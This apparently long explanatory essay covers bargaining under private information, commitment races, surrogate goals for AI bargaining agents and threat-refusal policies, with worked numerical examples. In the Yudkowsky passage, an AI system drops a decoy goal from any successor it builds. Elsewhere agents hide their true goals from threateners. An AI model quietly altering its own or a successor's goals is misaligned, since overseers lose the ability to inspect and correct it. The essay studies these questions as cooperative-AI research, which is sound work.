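Challenging gains Alice 5 dollars if Bob also challenges and 10 dollars if he does not, so both will challenge if an attempt costs less than 5 dollars. Both then become committed with probability q², or one quarter. The expected cost of conflict is therefore a quarter of 40 dollars, or 10 dollars, and each player ends up with less than their initial 50 dollars. Neither has any private information. They would gain by agreeing in advance not to make commitments, but the model excludes such an agreement because, following Schelling, these moves are part of the bargaining itself.

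Now suppose that each player's cost of making an attempt is private and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 dollars. A player challenges only if that cost is low enough. Baliga and Sjöström show that this game has a single equilibrium, in which a higher cost of fighting makes war more likely. The table shows the example at different costs of fighting. Once a fight would cost 50 dollars or more, an uncommitted player prefers to hand over everything, so the demand cannot rise further.

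| Cost of a fight to each player | Demand | Chance that each player challenges | Probability of conflict | Expected cost of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 22% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 70 | 40% | 4.0% | 1.60 |
| 40 | 90 | 67% | 11.1% | 8.89 |
| 50 | 100 | 77% | 14.8% | 14.79 |
| 70 | 100 | 67% | 11.1% | 15.56 |

When fights are more destructive, an uncommitted player will give up more to avoid one, so there is more to gain from being the only player committed. Up to 50 dollars of damage per fight, this incentive outweighs the fear of a collision. Beyond 50 dollars, the reward stops growing while collisions keep getting worse, so the players become more cautious. The expected loss still rises a little between 50 and 70 dollars, because fights become more damaging faster than they become less frequent. These figures exclude what the players spend on their challenges, which, like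 spending on arms, is lost whether or not they fight.

Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, prove a general version of this for two similar players in a slightly simpler game. A higher cost of conflict makes conflict more likely as long as a player facing a lone challenger would rather fight than surrender the whole prize. Once the cost is high enough that the player would rather surrender, raising it further makes conflict less likely. They connect the result to the stability-instability paradox in nuclear strategy, in which a country's acquiring nuclear weapons leads to more conventional conflict. One of their examples is Pakistan's use of terrorist groups against India under the protection of its nuclear arsenal.

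In Fearon's model, by contrast, a higher cost to Alice always makes her more cautious, and she becomes bolder only when she raises her estimate of what a fight would cost Bob. So whether more destructive conflict restrains a bargainer depends largely on whose costs rise and how much more the other side will then concede.

### What people did in the laboratory

Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, tested how people respond to these costs. They paired 316 students at the University of Jena to divide 200 units of money. Each player wrote down a proposal and the least they would accept, and a computer then picked one player in each pair at random as the proposer.

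If the two players failed to agree, one player, the defender, kept all 200 units and the other, the provoker, got 10. The provoker could accept this or escalate. Escalation cost both players the same fee and gave the provoker some chance of winning 80 of the 200 units. The researchers varied the fee and the chance of winning. In half the groups, they replaced the lottery with a guaranteed payment equal to its average result. Participants played up to eight rounds, each against a new opponent.

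| | Base | High cost | Low chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provoker's chance of winning | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Fee paid by each player | 10 | 58 | 10 |
| Provoker's average payoff from escalating (10 otherwise) | 56 | 8 | 8 |
| Defender's average payoff after escalation (200 otherwise) | 134 | 86 | 182 |
| Negotiations that failed | 53% | 37% | 49% |
| Provokers who chose to escalate | 86% | 60% | 56% |

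Purely self-interested players would always settle in the base condition, because the provoker's threat to escalate is credible. In the other two conditions, the provoker would never escalate, since 8 units is less than 10, so the defender would have nothing to fear and the players would never settle. The students, however, failed to agree about half the time in the base condition, and most provokers in the other two escalated at a loss.

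Provokers also escalated more often when the result was a gamble (73%) than when it was certain (56%). In Miettinen and colleagues' explanation, a provoker who sees the defender's larger payoff as a loss may gamble to narrow the gap, even if the gamble is a poor one on average.

A higher fee made defenders less aggressive. They offered provokers an average of 84 units in the high-cost condition, compared with 77 in the base condition and 71 when the provoker had little chance of winning. This fits the idea that people concede more when a fight would hurt them more. However, provokers did not significantly change their demands to take advantage of this, although the commitment model suggests they would.

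The experiment does not directly test that model, because only one player could escalate and nobody could make a binding commitment in advance. The stakes were also small. In the high-cost condition, escalating cost the provoker an average of 2 units, or 14 euro cents, and cost the defender 114 units. Some of these provokers may have escalated because it was a nearly free way to punish an opponent.

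Multiplying the two rates in each condition gives a rough estimate of how often a pair would both fail to agree and escalate: 46% in the base condition, 22% with the high fee and 27% with the low chance of winning. This assumes that provokers who were more likely to escalate were just as likely as the others to reach agreement. The two players' fees add up to 116 units in the high-fee condition and 20 in the other two, so the expected cost of escalation is about 9 units in the base condition, 26 with the high fee and 5 with the low chance of winning. Raising the fee roughly halved the number of fights but nearly tripled the expected loss, a pattern similar to the left-hand part of Alice's curve.

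### Losses that no procedure removes

Some of these losses come from the way the parties bargain, and a better procedure could prevent them. Finding out which losses would remain requires considering every possible procedure, with any number of offers, threats and mediators. Fey and Ramsay do this in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) by using the revelation principle. Under this principle, any equilibrium outcome of a bargaining game is also an outcome of a simple game in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such simple game always ends in peace, then no bargaining procedure does.

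Fey and Ramsay require that agreements be voluntary, so either side can reject a settlement and fight. They find that when each side's cost of fighting is its only private information, a side with a higher cost fights no more often, and does no better, than it would with a lower cost. This holds for every bargaining procedure, and under some procedures the sides never fight.

In Alice and Bob's dispute over 100 dollars, each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth 50 dollars to each of them minus what it costs them. An equal split is better for both, whatever Bob's cost is. A mediator could propose 50 dollars each without asking either of them anything, and both would accept. The 6.56 dollars they lose on average in Fearon's model is therefore avoidable.

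Alice has no reason to call in the mediator, though, because her ultimatum brings her an average of 55.63 dollars and the mediator would give her 50. For a version where Bob's cost has two possible values, Baliga and Sjöström show that no procedure gives Alice more than an ultimatum does, as long as Bob can lie about his cost and choose to fight. A procedure can prevent the waste only if the party that could make the ultimatum accepts the procedure or is forced to use it.

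Private information about strength is harder to deal with, because no single split may satisfy everyone. Suppose Alice and Bob can either split 100 dollars or fight over it, and a fight costs each of them 10 dollars. Bob knows whether he is strong and would win 70% of the time, or weak and would win 30% of the time. Alice knows only that there is a one-in-four chance he is strong. If he is strong, a fight is worth 60 dollars to him, so he will not settle for less. Alice expects to win 60% of the time, so a fight is worth 50 dollars to her. Satisfying both would take 110 dollars, which is more than they have to split.

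Paying Bob more only when he is strong would not work, because he would then claim to be strong when he was weak. The only way to discourage this is to make the claim risky. Baliga and Sjöström derive a formula under which a Bob who claims to be strong must face at least a 40% chance of a fight. If a strong Bob gets 60 dollars whenever they settle, a weak Bob who copied him would average 44, so the procedure has to give a weak Bob 44 dollars for admitting the truth. That leaves Alice with exactly the 50 dollars she requires. Bob is strong a quarter of the time, so under any procedure they fight at least 10% of the time, and the expected cost of conflict is at least 2 dollars.

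If Alice could make an ultimatum instead, she would demand 80 dollars. Bob would accept if he was weak and fight if he was strong, and the expected cost would be 5 dollars. A better procedure could thus save up to 3 of the 5 dollars. An outsider could save the rest by contributing 10 dollars, enough for both sides to settle peacefully. Fey and Ramsay discuss such subsidies from a third country or an international organisation.

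The problem gets worse if both sides' strengths are private. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, each player's strength can be anywhere on a scale, with every point equally likely. If moving along the whole scale would change either player's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, and a fight costs each of them 10 dollars, they must fight at least 25% of the time and lose an average of at least 5 dollars between them. If a fight cost each of them 20 dollars or more, peace would be possible. Whether the two sides are equally strong has little to do with whether they can settle. They may be unable to if they disagree about how far one of them is ahead, but they can split the prize if they agree that they are evenly matched.

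Fearon's example of a disagreement about relative strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces. States also seldom publish their war plans, because an enemy who knows them will fight better.

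Ordinary trade gives a well-known measure of how large an unavoidable loss can be. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's valuation are each private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever the buyer's valuation exceeded the seller's cost, their combined gain would average 1/6. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can achieve all these trades without a subsidy. To complete every worthwhile trade and keep both sides honest, the procedure would have to give each side the entire gain, for a total of twice what the trade produces.

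The best possible procedure achieves an average gain of 9/64 by letting the two trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The gap d between valuation and cost has a density of 1 − d when it is positive, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Trading whenever d is positive would give the full 1/6. The difference, 5/192, is about 16% of the possible gain.

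If the seller instead names a take-it-or-leave-it price, the average gain is 1/8 and the loss is 1/24. The best procedure would recover three-eighths of that loss, and no procedure could recover the rest. Trade is most like conflict when strength is private. Baliga and Sjöström point out that the theorem applies because no price suits every possible buyer and seller, just as no split suits both Alice and a strong Bob.

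All these limits assume that neither side can prove what it knows. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems might get around this by letting copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what is needed for a deal. If agents can also make disclosure conditional on a promise not to misuse it, a settlement without waste is always available. In practice, however, it might be impossible to establish an agent's willingness to fight without resource-intensive simulations, and AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can open themselves to inspection.

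Better disclosure would also do little about incompatible commitments, since agents may have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Clifton suggests that commitments include a fallback, so that two agents with incompatible demands try another round of bargaining before they fight.

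## Surrogate goals and the expected bargaining loss they bring

A fallback like the one Clifton suggests helps only if both sides adopt it. Bob can also make a refusal less dangerous without Alice's agreement, by giving his bargaining agent a surrogate goal. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. In Baumann's example, someone who fears death threats starts to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist who believes this can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. If the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the sphere is made but nobody is killed.

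### Burning money instead

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this idea to the advertising example. Bob tells his agent to mind Alice burning 100 dollars as much as it minds her spending 100 dollars on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent still refuses three times in ten and Alice still follows through after one refusal in five, the outcomes are as follows.

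| Outcome | Probability | Bob (target) | Alice (threatener) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.70 | −40 | +40 | 0 |
| Agent refuses, Alice backs down | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent refuses, Alice burns the money | 0.06 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Expected value | | −28 | +22 | −6 |

Bob's expected loss falls from 40 dollars to 28. Alice still expects to make 22 dollars, so the joint loss falls from 18 dollars to 6, which is the money she still burns.

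The surrogate does not reduce the 28 dollars that Bob expects to hand over, and Baumann says this part of the problem needs other solutions. It also works only if Bob's agent yields as often as before. Bob has no reason to give up business to stop Alice burning her own money. If his agent reasoned the same way and always refused, Alice would expect to lose 20 dollars by threatening to burn money and to gain 22 by threatening the advertisements, so she would go back to threatening the advertisements.

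With a perfect surrogate, Alice is indifferent between the two threats, so she might choose the advertisements anyway. Bob can give her a reason to prefer the surrogate threat by having his agent respond in the same way to the burning of 99 dollars, which raises her expected payoff from 22 dollars to 22.06. Alternatively, the agent could yield slightly less often to threats of advertising, but Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, would then face an agent that yields less often than it would have by default.

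They also mention that a surrogate goal has an advantage over paying Alice to go away. To choose a payment, Bob would have to estimate how much she could expect to get from threatening him, which is 22 dollars here but hard to know in practice. He doesn't need this estimate to adopt a surrogate goal, because the goal doesn't change how much she can expect to get.

### Conditions for a good surrogate

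A surrogate goal must not interfere with the agent's original goals when nobody is making threats. An agent that hated all burning of money might waste Bob's resources on stopping strangers from doing it. Oesterheld and colleagues tested their language-model agents for this side effect. Baumann's sphere avoids the problem because it is so rare that the goal almost never matters. He prefers a dormant goal, which takes effect only when someone makes a threat, but he expects it to be difficult for the agent to reliably tell threats from offers of trade.

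The surrogate should also be separate from the original goal, or a threatener can target both at once. Someone who adopted "prevent murder" as a surrogate for his own survival would gain nothing, since a death threat targets both. Even if the goals are separate, a threatener who wants the largest possible threat might combine them. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate without an upper limit, such as a dislike of platinum spheres that grows with their size. A threatener who wants to make a larger threat can then threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of adding a threat against the original goal.

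Alice must also believe that the surrogate goal is real, because she chooses what to threaten based on what she thinks Bob's agent cares about. If she thinks the goal is a ruse, she threatens the advertisements, and Bob is no worse off than by default. Convincing her is harder after the agent adopts the goal than before, since an agent that truly dislikes burning money has a reason to hide it. Baumann recommends announcing the goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start.

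The bargaining loss results from the condition of threatener-neutrality, which says that the surrogate should make threats neither more nor less attractive than before. A threatener-friendly surrogate helps extortionists gain resources. A threatener-hostile one leaves them worse off, so they may try to deter its adoption by threatening to punish anyone who adopts it. They would direct that punishment at the original goal, because they have to deter the target before it adopts the surrogate. Baumann does not think this rules out hostile measures, but he would introduce a surrogate before trying any of them, so that the punishment would be directed at the surrogate instead.

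Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances vary. A new mining technique could make platinum spheres cheaper, and some threateners may find them easier to make than others do. Baumann proposes a rule that picks a different surrogate for each situation, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal.

The choice of surrogate goal is complicated further when a threat can pressure other people too. If a man's relatives also want him to live, a death threat pressures the whole family, whereas a threat to make his sphere pressures only him. The relatives would need related surrogate goals, and people with different concerns would need different ones. Baumann sees no obvious way for many agents to coordinate on this scheme, and some might do better by breaking it.

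Eliezer Yudkowsky, who arrived at a similar idea independently, thought it would fail for another reason. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, the decoy is a piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters, which an AI system regards as the worst thing that could exist. The system would notice that nobody has any reason to produce the paper except that the system dislikes it, so it would leave the dislike out of any successor it built. Baumann accepts that an agent would have this incentive to drop the decoy, and that it might also be tempted to protect the decoy with a second one. He answers that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again, though he admits it is unclear how. An agent that chose a whole policy in advance and stuck to it would not need to change its goals at all, because its policy could be to take threats against the decoy seriously.

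Baumann also describes a more ambitious version, in which the agent dislikes something that its principal would welcome. For example, Bob's agent might hate to see Alice give 100 dollars to Bob's favourite charity. If the agent refused Alice's demand and she carried out her threat, the charity would receive the money that she would otherwise have burned. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle.

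### A price for deflecting threats

If Bob knew Alice's costs exactly, he could make the surrogate slightly less costly for her to threaten, deflect every threat, and lose almost nothing himself. Baumann's 2019 model covers the case where she knows her costs and he does not.

In the basic threat game, Bob gives in if the demand R is less than the harm T multiplied by the chance that Alice would carry out the threat. She carries it out if her payoff from doing so is zero or more.

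Baumann then adds a surrogate that Alice fully believes in. Let O be her payoff from executing a threat against the original goal, and S her payoff from executing one against the surrogate. Both will usually be negative. Bob's agent responds to the two threats in the same way, so Alice prefers whichever she could carry out more cheaply, and she threatens the surrogate if S is greater than O. If p is the probability that she ends up carrying out a threat, and each deflection of an executed threat saves Bob T, his expected gain from the surrogate is

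p × T × P(S > O).

The cost to Bob comes through the Nash solution, under which he concedes α(T − C)/2 to a threat that would cost Alice C to execute. Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the credibility of the threat. For a threat against the original goal, C is −O, so Bob concedes α(T + O)/2. For one against the surrogate, he concedes α(T + S)/2, because his agent treats the harm as if it were still T. The difference is α(S − O)/2, and Bob pays it only if S is greater than O, since otherwise Alice ignores the surrogate. The expected bargaining loss is therefore

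(α/2) × E[(S − O)⁺],

where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero.

In the advertisement example, with α = 0.2, Bob settles for 10 dollars without a surrogate. If burning money had the same effect on his agent but cost Alice only 80 dollars, he would settle for 12 dollars, so his bargaining loss would be 2 dollars.

Baumann illustrates the trade-off with normal distributions. S and O vary independently, each with variance 1, and S is higher by μ on average, so S − O has mean μ and variance 2. A higher μ means a more threatener-friendly surrogate. The probability that S exceeds O is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and

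E[(S − O)⁺] = μΦ(μ/√2) + e^(−μ²/4)/√π.

The table uses p = 0.1 and α = 0.5. It shows the full calculation for a harm of T = 20, but only the net gain for T = 2. The small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| μ | Threats deflected | Gain (T = 20) | Bargaining loss | Net gain (T = 20) | Net gain (T = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
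| 1 | 76% | 1.52 | 0.30 | 1.22 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.84 | 0.51 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.97 | 0.75 | 1.21 | −0.56 |

A surrogate that is neutral on average (μ = 0) deflects only half of the threats, because half the time Alice privately finds the original goal easier to target. Raising μ makes the surrogate an easier target, which deflects more threats but also increases what Bob concedes to the threats it already deflected. Going from μ = 2 to μ = 3 prevents another 0.12 in harm but adds 0.24 in concessions. With T = 20, the best μ is about 1.9, which deflects 91% of threats. With T = 2, any surrogate with μ ≥ 0 increases Bob's overall loss.

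Baumann concludes that private information makes it impossible to deflect most threats while keeping the bargaining loss arbitrarily small. This holds for a given spread in S − O, but the spread depends partly on the choice of surrogate. If whatever makes advertising unusually costly for Alice also makes burning money unusually costly, S and O are correlated, which narrows the spread. Deflecting 95% of threats brings a bargaining loss of 0.59 if S and O are independent, 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9 and 0.06 if it is 0.99. This is a strong argument for surrogates that closely resemble the original threat. For example, burning 100 dollars is much more like spending 100 dollars on advertising than making a platinum sphere is.

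### What the model holds fixed

The formula for the gain multiplies p by the probability that S exceeds O, which treats the two as independent. In the basic game, however, Alice executes a threat only if her payoff from doing so is at least zero. The threats she would carry out against the original goal are therefore those with a high O, and a high O also makes her less likely to switch to the surrogate.

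The effect is large. Suppose that Bob always refuses, so that p is the 10% chance that O is at least zero. If S and O are independent and have the same distribution, the formula implies that the surrogate deflects 5 executions per 100 threats. The correct number is 0.5 per 100, since the probability that O is in its top tenth and S is higher still is 0.1 × 0.1/2. The formula gives too high a number because nearly all the deflected threats are bluffs.

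| μ | Executions deflected per 100 threats, by the formula | The same, if execution depends on O | Corrected net gain (T = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.96 |

After this correction, the neutral surrogate loses Bob slightly more than it saves him, even with T = 20. The best surrogate now has a μ between 3 and 4, which makes it much more favorable to threateners than the previous best. A surrogate that resembles the original threat also does better here. If S equals O plus a difference unrelated to O, the original formula is exactly right.

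The model also keeps α constant, which makes the friendly surrogates look better than they should. At μ = 3, Alice would be willing to execute a threat against the surrogate about 96% of the time, compared with 10% for the original goal. By the rule in the basic game, an agent that takes the surrogate as seriously as the original should now yield to demands of up to about 19, whereas before it would have refused anything above 2. Bob's true bargaining loss could therefore be many times the 0.75 in the table.

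The calculation is also somewhat inconsistent, because it derives the gain from bargaining that fails and the loss from the Nash solution, which assumes that bargaining succeeds. If bargaining sometimes fails, Bob makes the extra concession only when it succeeds, so the formula slightly overstates this part of his loss.

The model measures the loss per threat and assumes that the surrogate does not change the number of threats. This is reasonable for the perfect surrogate, since Alice expects to make 22 dollars with or without it. A friendly surrogate makes threatening more profitable, so it should lead to more threats. In the earlier example of a device that raised Alice's receipts from 40 dollars to 45, Bob's loss per threat fell from 40 dollars to 31.50. He would lose this saving if the extra profit led to 27% more threats. The joint loss per threat fell from 18 dollars to 6, so the number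 of threats would have to triple for the total joint loss to return to its original level. Agents might also change their demands in response to the protection, but that is a separate problem.

### Whether any surrogate is worth having

For normal distributions, Baumann's formulas imply that a surrogate always yields a net gain if it is unattractive enough to threateners. On average, each deflected threat gains Bob pT and loses him α/2 times the margin by which S exceeds O. If the surrogate is very unattractive to threateners, Alice rarely chooses it, and when she does the margin tends to be tiny. The loss per deflected threat then shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at pT. The formulas therefore do not quite support Baumann's statement that, depending on the values of T, p and α, there may be no degree of threatener-friendliness that makes a surrogate worthwhile.

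With T = 2, Bob's largest net gain is about 0.003, at a μ of about −1.9. This is less than 2% of his expected harm by default, which was 0.2. The surrogate deflects roughly one threat in ten. Such a surrogate is hostile only in a weak sense, because Alice can always ignore it and threaten the original goal, so she has nothing to punish Bob for.

This small gain depends on how execution is modelled and on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If execution depends on O, the few threats that a hostile surrogate deflects are almost all ones that Alice would never have carried out, and no surrogate gives Bob a net gain unless T is above about 8. If S − O instead follows a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails, with the same variance, the average margin never falls below 1, however hostile the surrogate. Bob then loses at least 0.25 in concessions for each deflected threat and saves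 0.20. Baumann's claim is therefore right for many plausible cases, though not for the example he chose.

### Rare and very large harms

The gain from a surrogate grows in proportion to T, but the formula for the bargaining loss does not include T. A few threats with enormous harms can therefore determine whether the gain exceeds the loss. By Baumann's formula, with p = 0.1 and α = 0.5 as before, the gain from the surrogate with μ = 2 equals the bargaining loss when the average harm is about 5.6.

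Suppose that 99 threats in 100 would do a harm of 2 and the remaining one would do a harm of 2,000. The average harm is about 22, and the surrogate gives Bob a net gain of 1.51 per threat. Without the rare case, he would lose 0.33 per threat. If the large harm occurs once in 1,000 threats instead of once in 100, the average drops to 4 and he loses 0.14 per threat. Whether the surrogate helps Bob therefore depends on the frequency of an event he may never have seen, and his estimate of that frequency could easily be off by a factor of ten.

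Baumann is interested in surrogate goals because he wants to prevent threats that would cause suffering on a vast scale. He argues that if T is large, avoiding very bad outcomes may well outweigh the worse bargaining position. This assumes that the spread of Alice's private costs does not grow with the harm. If a threat that does a hundred times as much harm also has costs that vary a hundred times as much, the gain from a surrogate and the bargaining loss grow together, and large harms give no special reason to adopt one.

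### Convincing the threatener

All of this assumes that Alice believes in the surrogate, and even a little doubt reduces what Bob saves. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob's agent is only pretending to care about burned money and would always refuse. If burning costs her c dollars, she can expect 0.95 × (28 − 0.06c) − 0.05 × 0.2c dollars from the threat, where the first term is for a genuine agent and the second for a pretender. This is at least the 22 dollars she expects from threatening the advertisements only if c is below about 69 dollars. By Baumann's formula, lowering c from the original 100 dollars to 69 costs Bob about 3 dollars in extra concessions, out of the 12 that the surrogate saves him. If her doubt exceeds about 21%, she would prefer to threaten the advertisements even if the surrogate threat cost her nothing to execute.

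The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk includes such a discount in its definition of a surrogate goal. The target must be as likely to concede to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener somewhat more to carry out. The ratio of the two costs can compensate threateners for the risk that the surrogate is not genuine. If they are sure it is genuine, the ratio can be very close to one, and according to the agenda, their demands should rise very slightly at most.

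Doubt about how strongly the agent cares can matter even if Alice does not suspect a trick. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who knows how vulnerable the original goal is but has only a rough estimate for the surrogate. If her profit rises in proportion to the target's vulnerability, the rough estimate does no harm, because only the average matters to her. If she mainly fears picking a target that does not care, the surrogate has to look much more vulnerable than the original goal before she will choose it. In one example, her utility is 1 − 1/x for a target of vulnerability x, and her estimate for the surrogate follows a lognormal distribution. The surrogate must then seem about 2.7 times as vulnerable on average as the original goal if the logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, and about 55 times as vulnerable if the standard deviation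 is 2. Baumann calls this a severe loss of bargaining power, but adds that real threateners may not have preferences that produce it.

Observers usually learn what an agent values by watching what it does. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that this puts credibility in conflict with non-interference. An agent that often acts to protect Bob's business gives Alice good evidence that it cares about the business. If it never spends anything on preventing money from being burned, she has no such evidence that it cares about the surrogate goal. Bob could let it waste some resources to demonstrate that it does, but this would be another loss to weigh against the benefit.

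As a solution, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests building AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* names two capabilities that could help: further training to give a system a surrogate goal, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Whether such tools could reduce Alice's doubt below the 21% in the example is an empirical question.

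Inspection does not help if the threatener never looks at the individual. In a fistfight, people aim for the face because everyone dislikes being hit there. A fighter who claimed to dislike a tap on the chest even more would convince nobody. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* suggests this may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare among humans. Much of the population would have to adopt the same surrogate before opponents took account of it. This would be less of a problem for AI agents if they could identify each other and check before making a threat.

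A surrogate can copy a threat's effect on the target's decisions, but not the other benefits of carrying the threat out, just as a tap on the chest cannot knock an opponent out the way a punch can. Advertisements against Bob might leave his firm too weak to compete with Alice next year, which would benefit her whatever his agent cares about. Suppose the advertisements cost her 100 dollars but would bring her 30 dollars of future business, so that their net cost is 70 dollars. Alice would then rather run the advertisements than burn 100 dollars. For burning money to be an adequate substitute, Bob's agent would have to respond to the burning of 70 dollars or less as it would to the advertisements.

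The timing of the surrogate may also matter. If Bob first fixes how his agent will respond to threats and adds the surrogate later, he makes the first decision knowing that a refusal will never hurt him. If he adopts the surrogate first, an agent that has something to lose from a refusal makes that decision. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, surrogate goals may therefore work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments.

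## What it costs to refuse threats

Bob could instead tell his agent never to give in, which is meant to make threats unprofitable so that fewer people try them. A surrogate goal leaves threats as profitable as before but makes the executed ones harmless. How much Bob loses by refusing depends on how many threateners he deters.

### How much a refusal policy has to deter

Suppose first that refusing deters nobody, and that Alice still runs the advertisements after one refusal in five. Bob then expects to lose 40 dollars per threat, the same as if he yielded, but the joint loss rises from 18 dollars to 60.

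If the policy deters a share s of the threats Bob would otherwise have received, his expected loss per original threat falls to 40(1 − s) dollars. With a perfect surrogate goal, the loss would be 28 dollars, all in concessions. Refusal is therefore better for him if 40(1 − s) is less than 28, so s must exceed 0.3.

Refusal must deter more threats to reduce the joint loss than to reduce Bob's own loss. If it deters a share s of threats, the joint loss is 60(1 − s) dollars, which is below the original 18 dollars only if s exceeds 0.7, and below the surrogate's 6 dollars only if s exceeds 0.9. If the policy deters half of all threats, Bob does better by refusing, but he and Alice together lose 30 dollars, compared with 6 under the surrogate.

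Bob's threshold also depends on how often Alice follows through. In general, refusing is better for him than using a perfect surrogate when s exceeds 1 − (1 − q)R/(eT), where q is his default refusal rate. The next table uses q = 0.3.

| Chance that Alice follows through (e) | Bob's loss if he always refuses and deters nobody | Deterrence needed to beat default play | Deterrence needed to beat a perfect surrogate |
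|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | none | none |
| 20% | 40 | any | 30% |
| 50% | 100 | 42% | 72% |
| 100% | 200 | 56% | 86% |

The policy may also change which threateners Bob faces. Bluffers lose nothing by threatening someone who refuses, so they may continue, but they do no harm. People who gain something from following through may also continue. If the remaining threateners follow through half the time, Bob has to deter 72% of threats, even if threateners used to follow through on an average of one threat in five.

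### Refusing just often enough

Bob does not have to refuse every time to make Alice's threat unprofitable. She gains R when he yields and loses eC on average when he refuses, so she stops profiting once he refuses more often than R/(R + eC). With her original numbers, this is 40/60, or two-thirds. If she threatens him anyway, the joint loss is 40 dollars instead of 60. If she were certain to follow through, he would need to refuse only 29% of the time. The less a threat costs Alice to carry out, the more often Bob must refuse, however much harm it does. If the advertisements cost her 10 dollars instead of 100, and she still followed through one time in five, he would have to refuse more than 95% of the time.

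Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule for the ultimatum game, in which Alice proposes how to split 10 dollars and Bob either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. Suppose Bob thinks 5 dollars each is fair. If Alice demands 6, he accepts with a probability just under 5/6. She then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, so she would do better to ask for 5. Bob refuses slightly more than one time in six, so their expected joint loss is just over 1.67 dollars, compared with 10 dollars if he were certain to refuse.

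| Alice's demand | Bob accepts just under | Bob's average payoff | Expected joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 4.44 |

In a message reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Yudkowsky takes a little more off the probability of acceptance at each step, so that a bigger demand always brings Alice less on average. He says the rule is meant to limit the damage when people honestly disagree about what is fair. He also concedes that nobody has derived it from first principles.

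Other rules would also make the fair split Alice's best demand. A reader of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) suggested accepting an offer of x dollars with probability x/10. That rule accepts an offer of 4 dollars only 40% of the time, so the expected joint loss is 6 dollars. Yudkowsky's rule accepts as often as it can without letting Alice gain from an unfair demand.

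Samin applies the same rule to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and each loses 100 if they crash. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time and still leave the committed driver worse off than with the coin toss, with an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85. The pair then loses an average of 6 to crashes, compared with 200 if the other driver never swerves.

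The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which did not use lotteries. Two programs play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma that gives them 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One program treats 12 each as fair, and the other insists on 13 for itself and 11 for its partner. The first can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, since the other then gets less than the 12 it turned down. Together they lose 3, instead of the 8 they would lose if they never cooperated. Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other considers its fair share, here 11 and 12, which loses only 1. But under his version neither side loses anything by naming a lower share for the other, so even a slightly spiteful program could ruin the deal.

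Bob's rejections also have to be final. If he would accept an equal split after turning down a first offer, Alice can open by demanding 9 dollars. Even if he accepts that demand only half the time, she averages 7 dollars, because she gets 5 the other half. Samin suggests refusing every opening offer from such a bargainer and explaining the rule before the final offer. But a reader pointed out that people sometimes improve an offer because they have learned something new, and a target who rejects all second offers would lose those deals.

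### A fair share that threats do not shift

Partial refusal starts from a fair share. If Bob used Nash's solution with variable threats to calculate his fair share of the joint venture with Alice, her small campaign would cut it from 50 dollars to 35 before he had refused anything. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022) points out that the coco value has the same problem.

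The pseudonymous writer Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom behind the coco value, that gaining an option never leaves a player worse off. The game of Chicken is a counterexample. A driver whose car was built without a steering wheel does well because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car is given a steering wheel, opponents will start demanding that he swerve.

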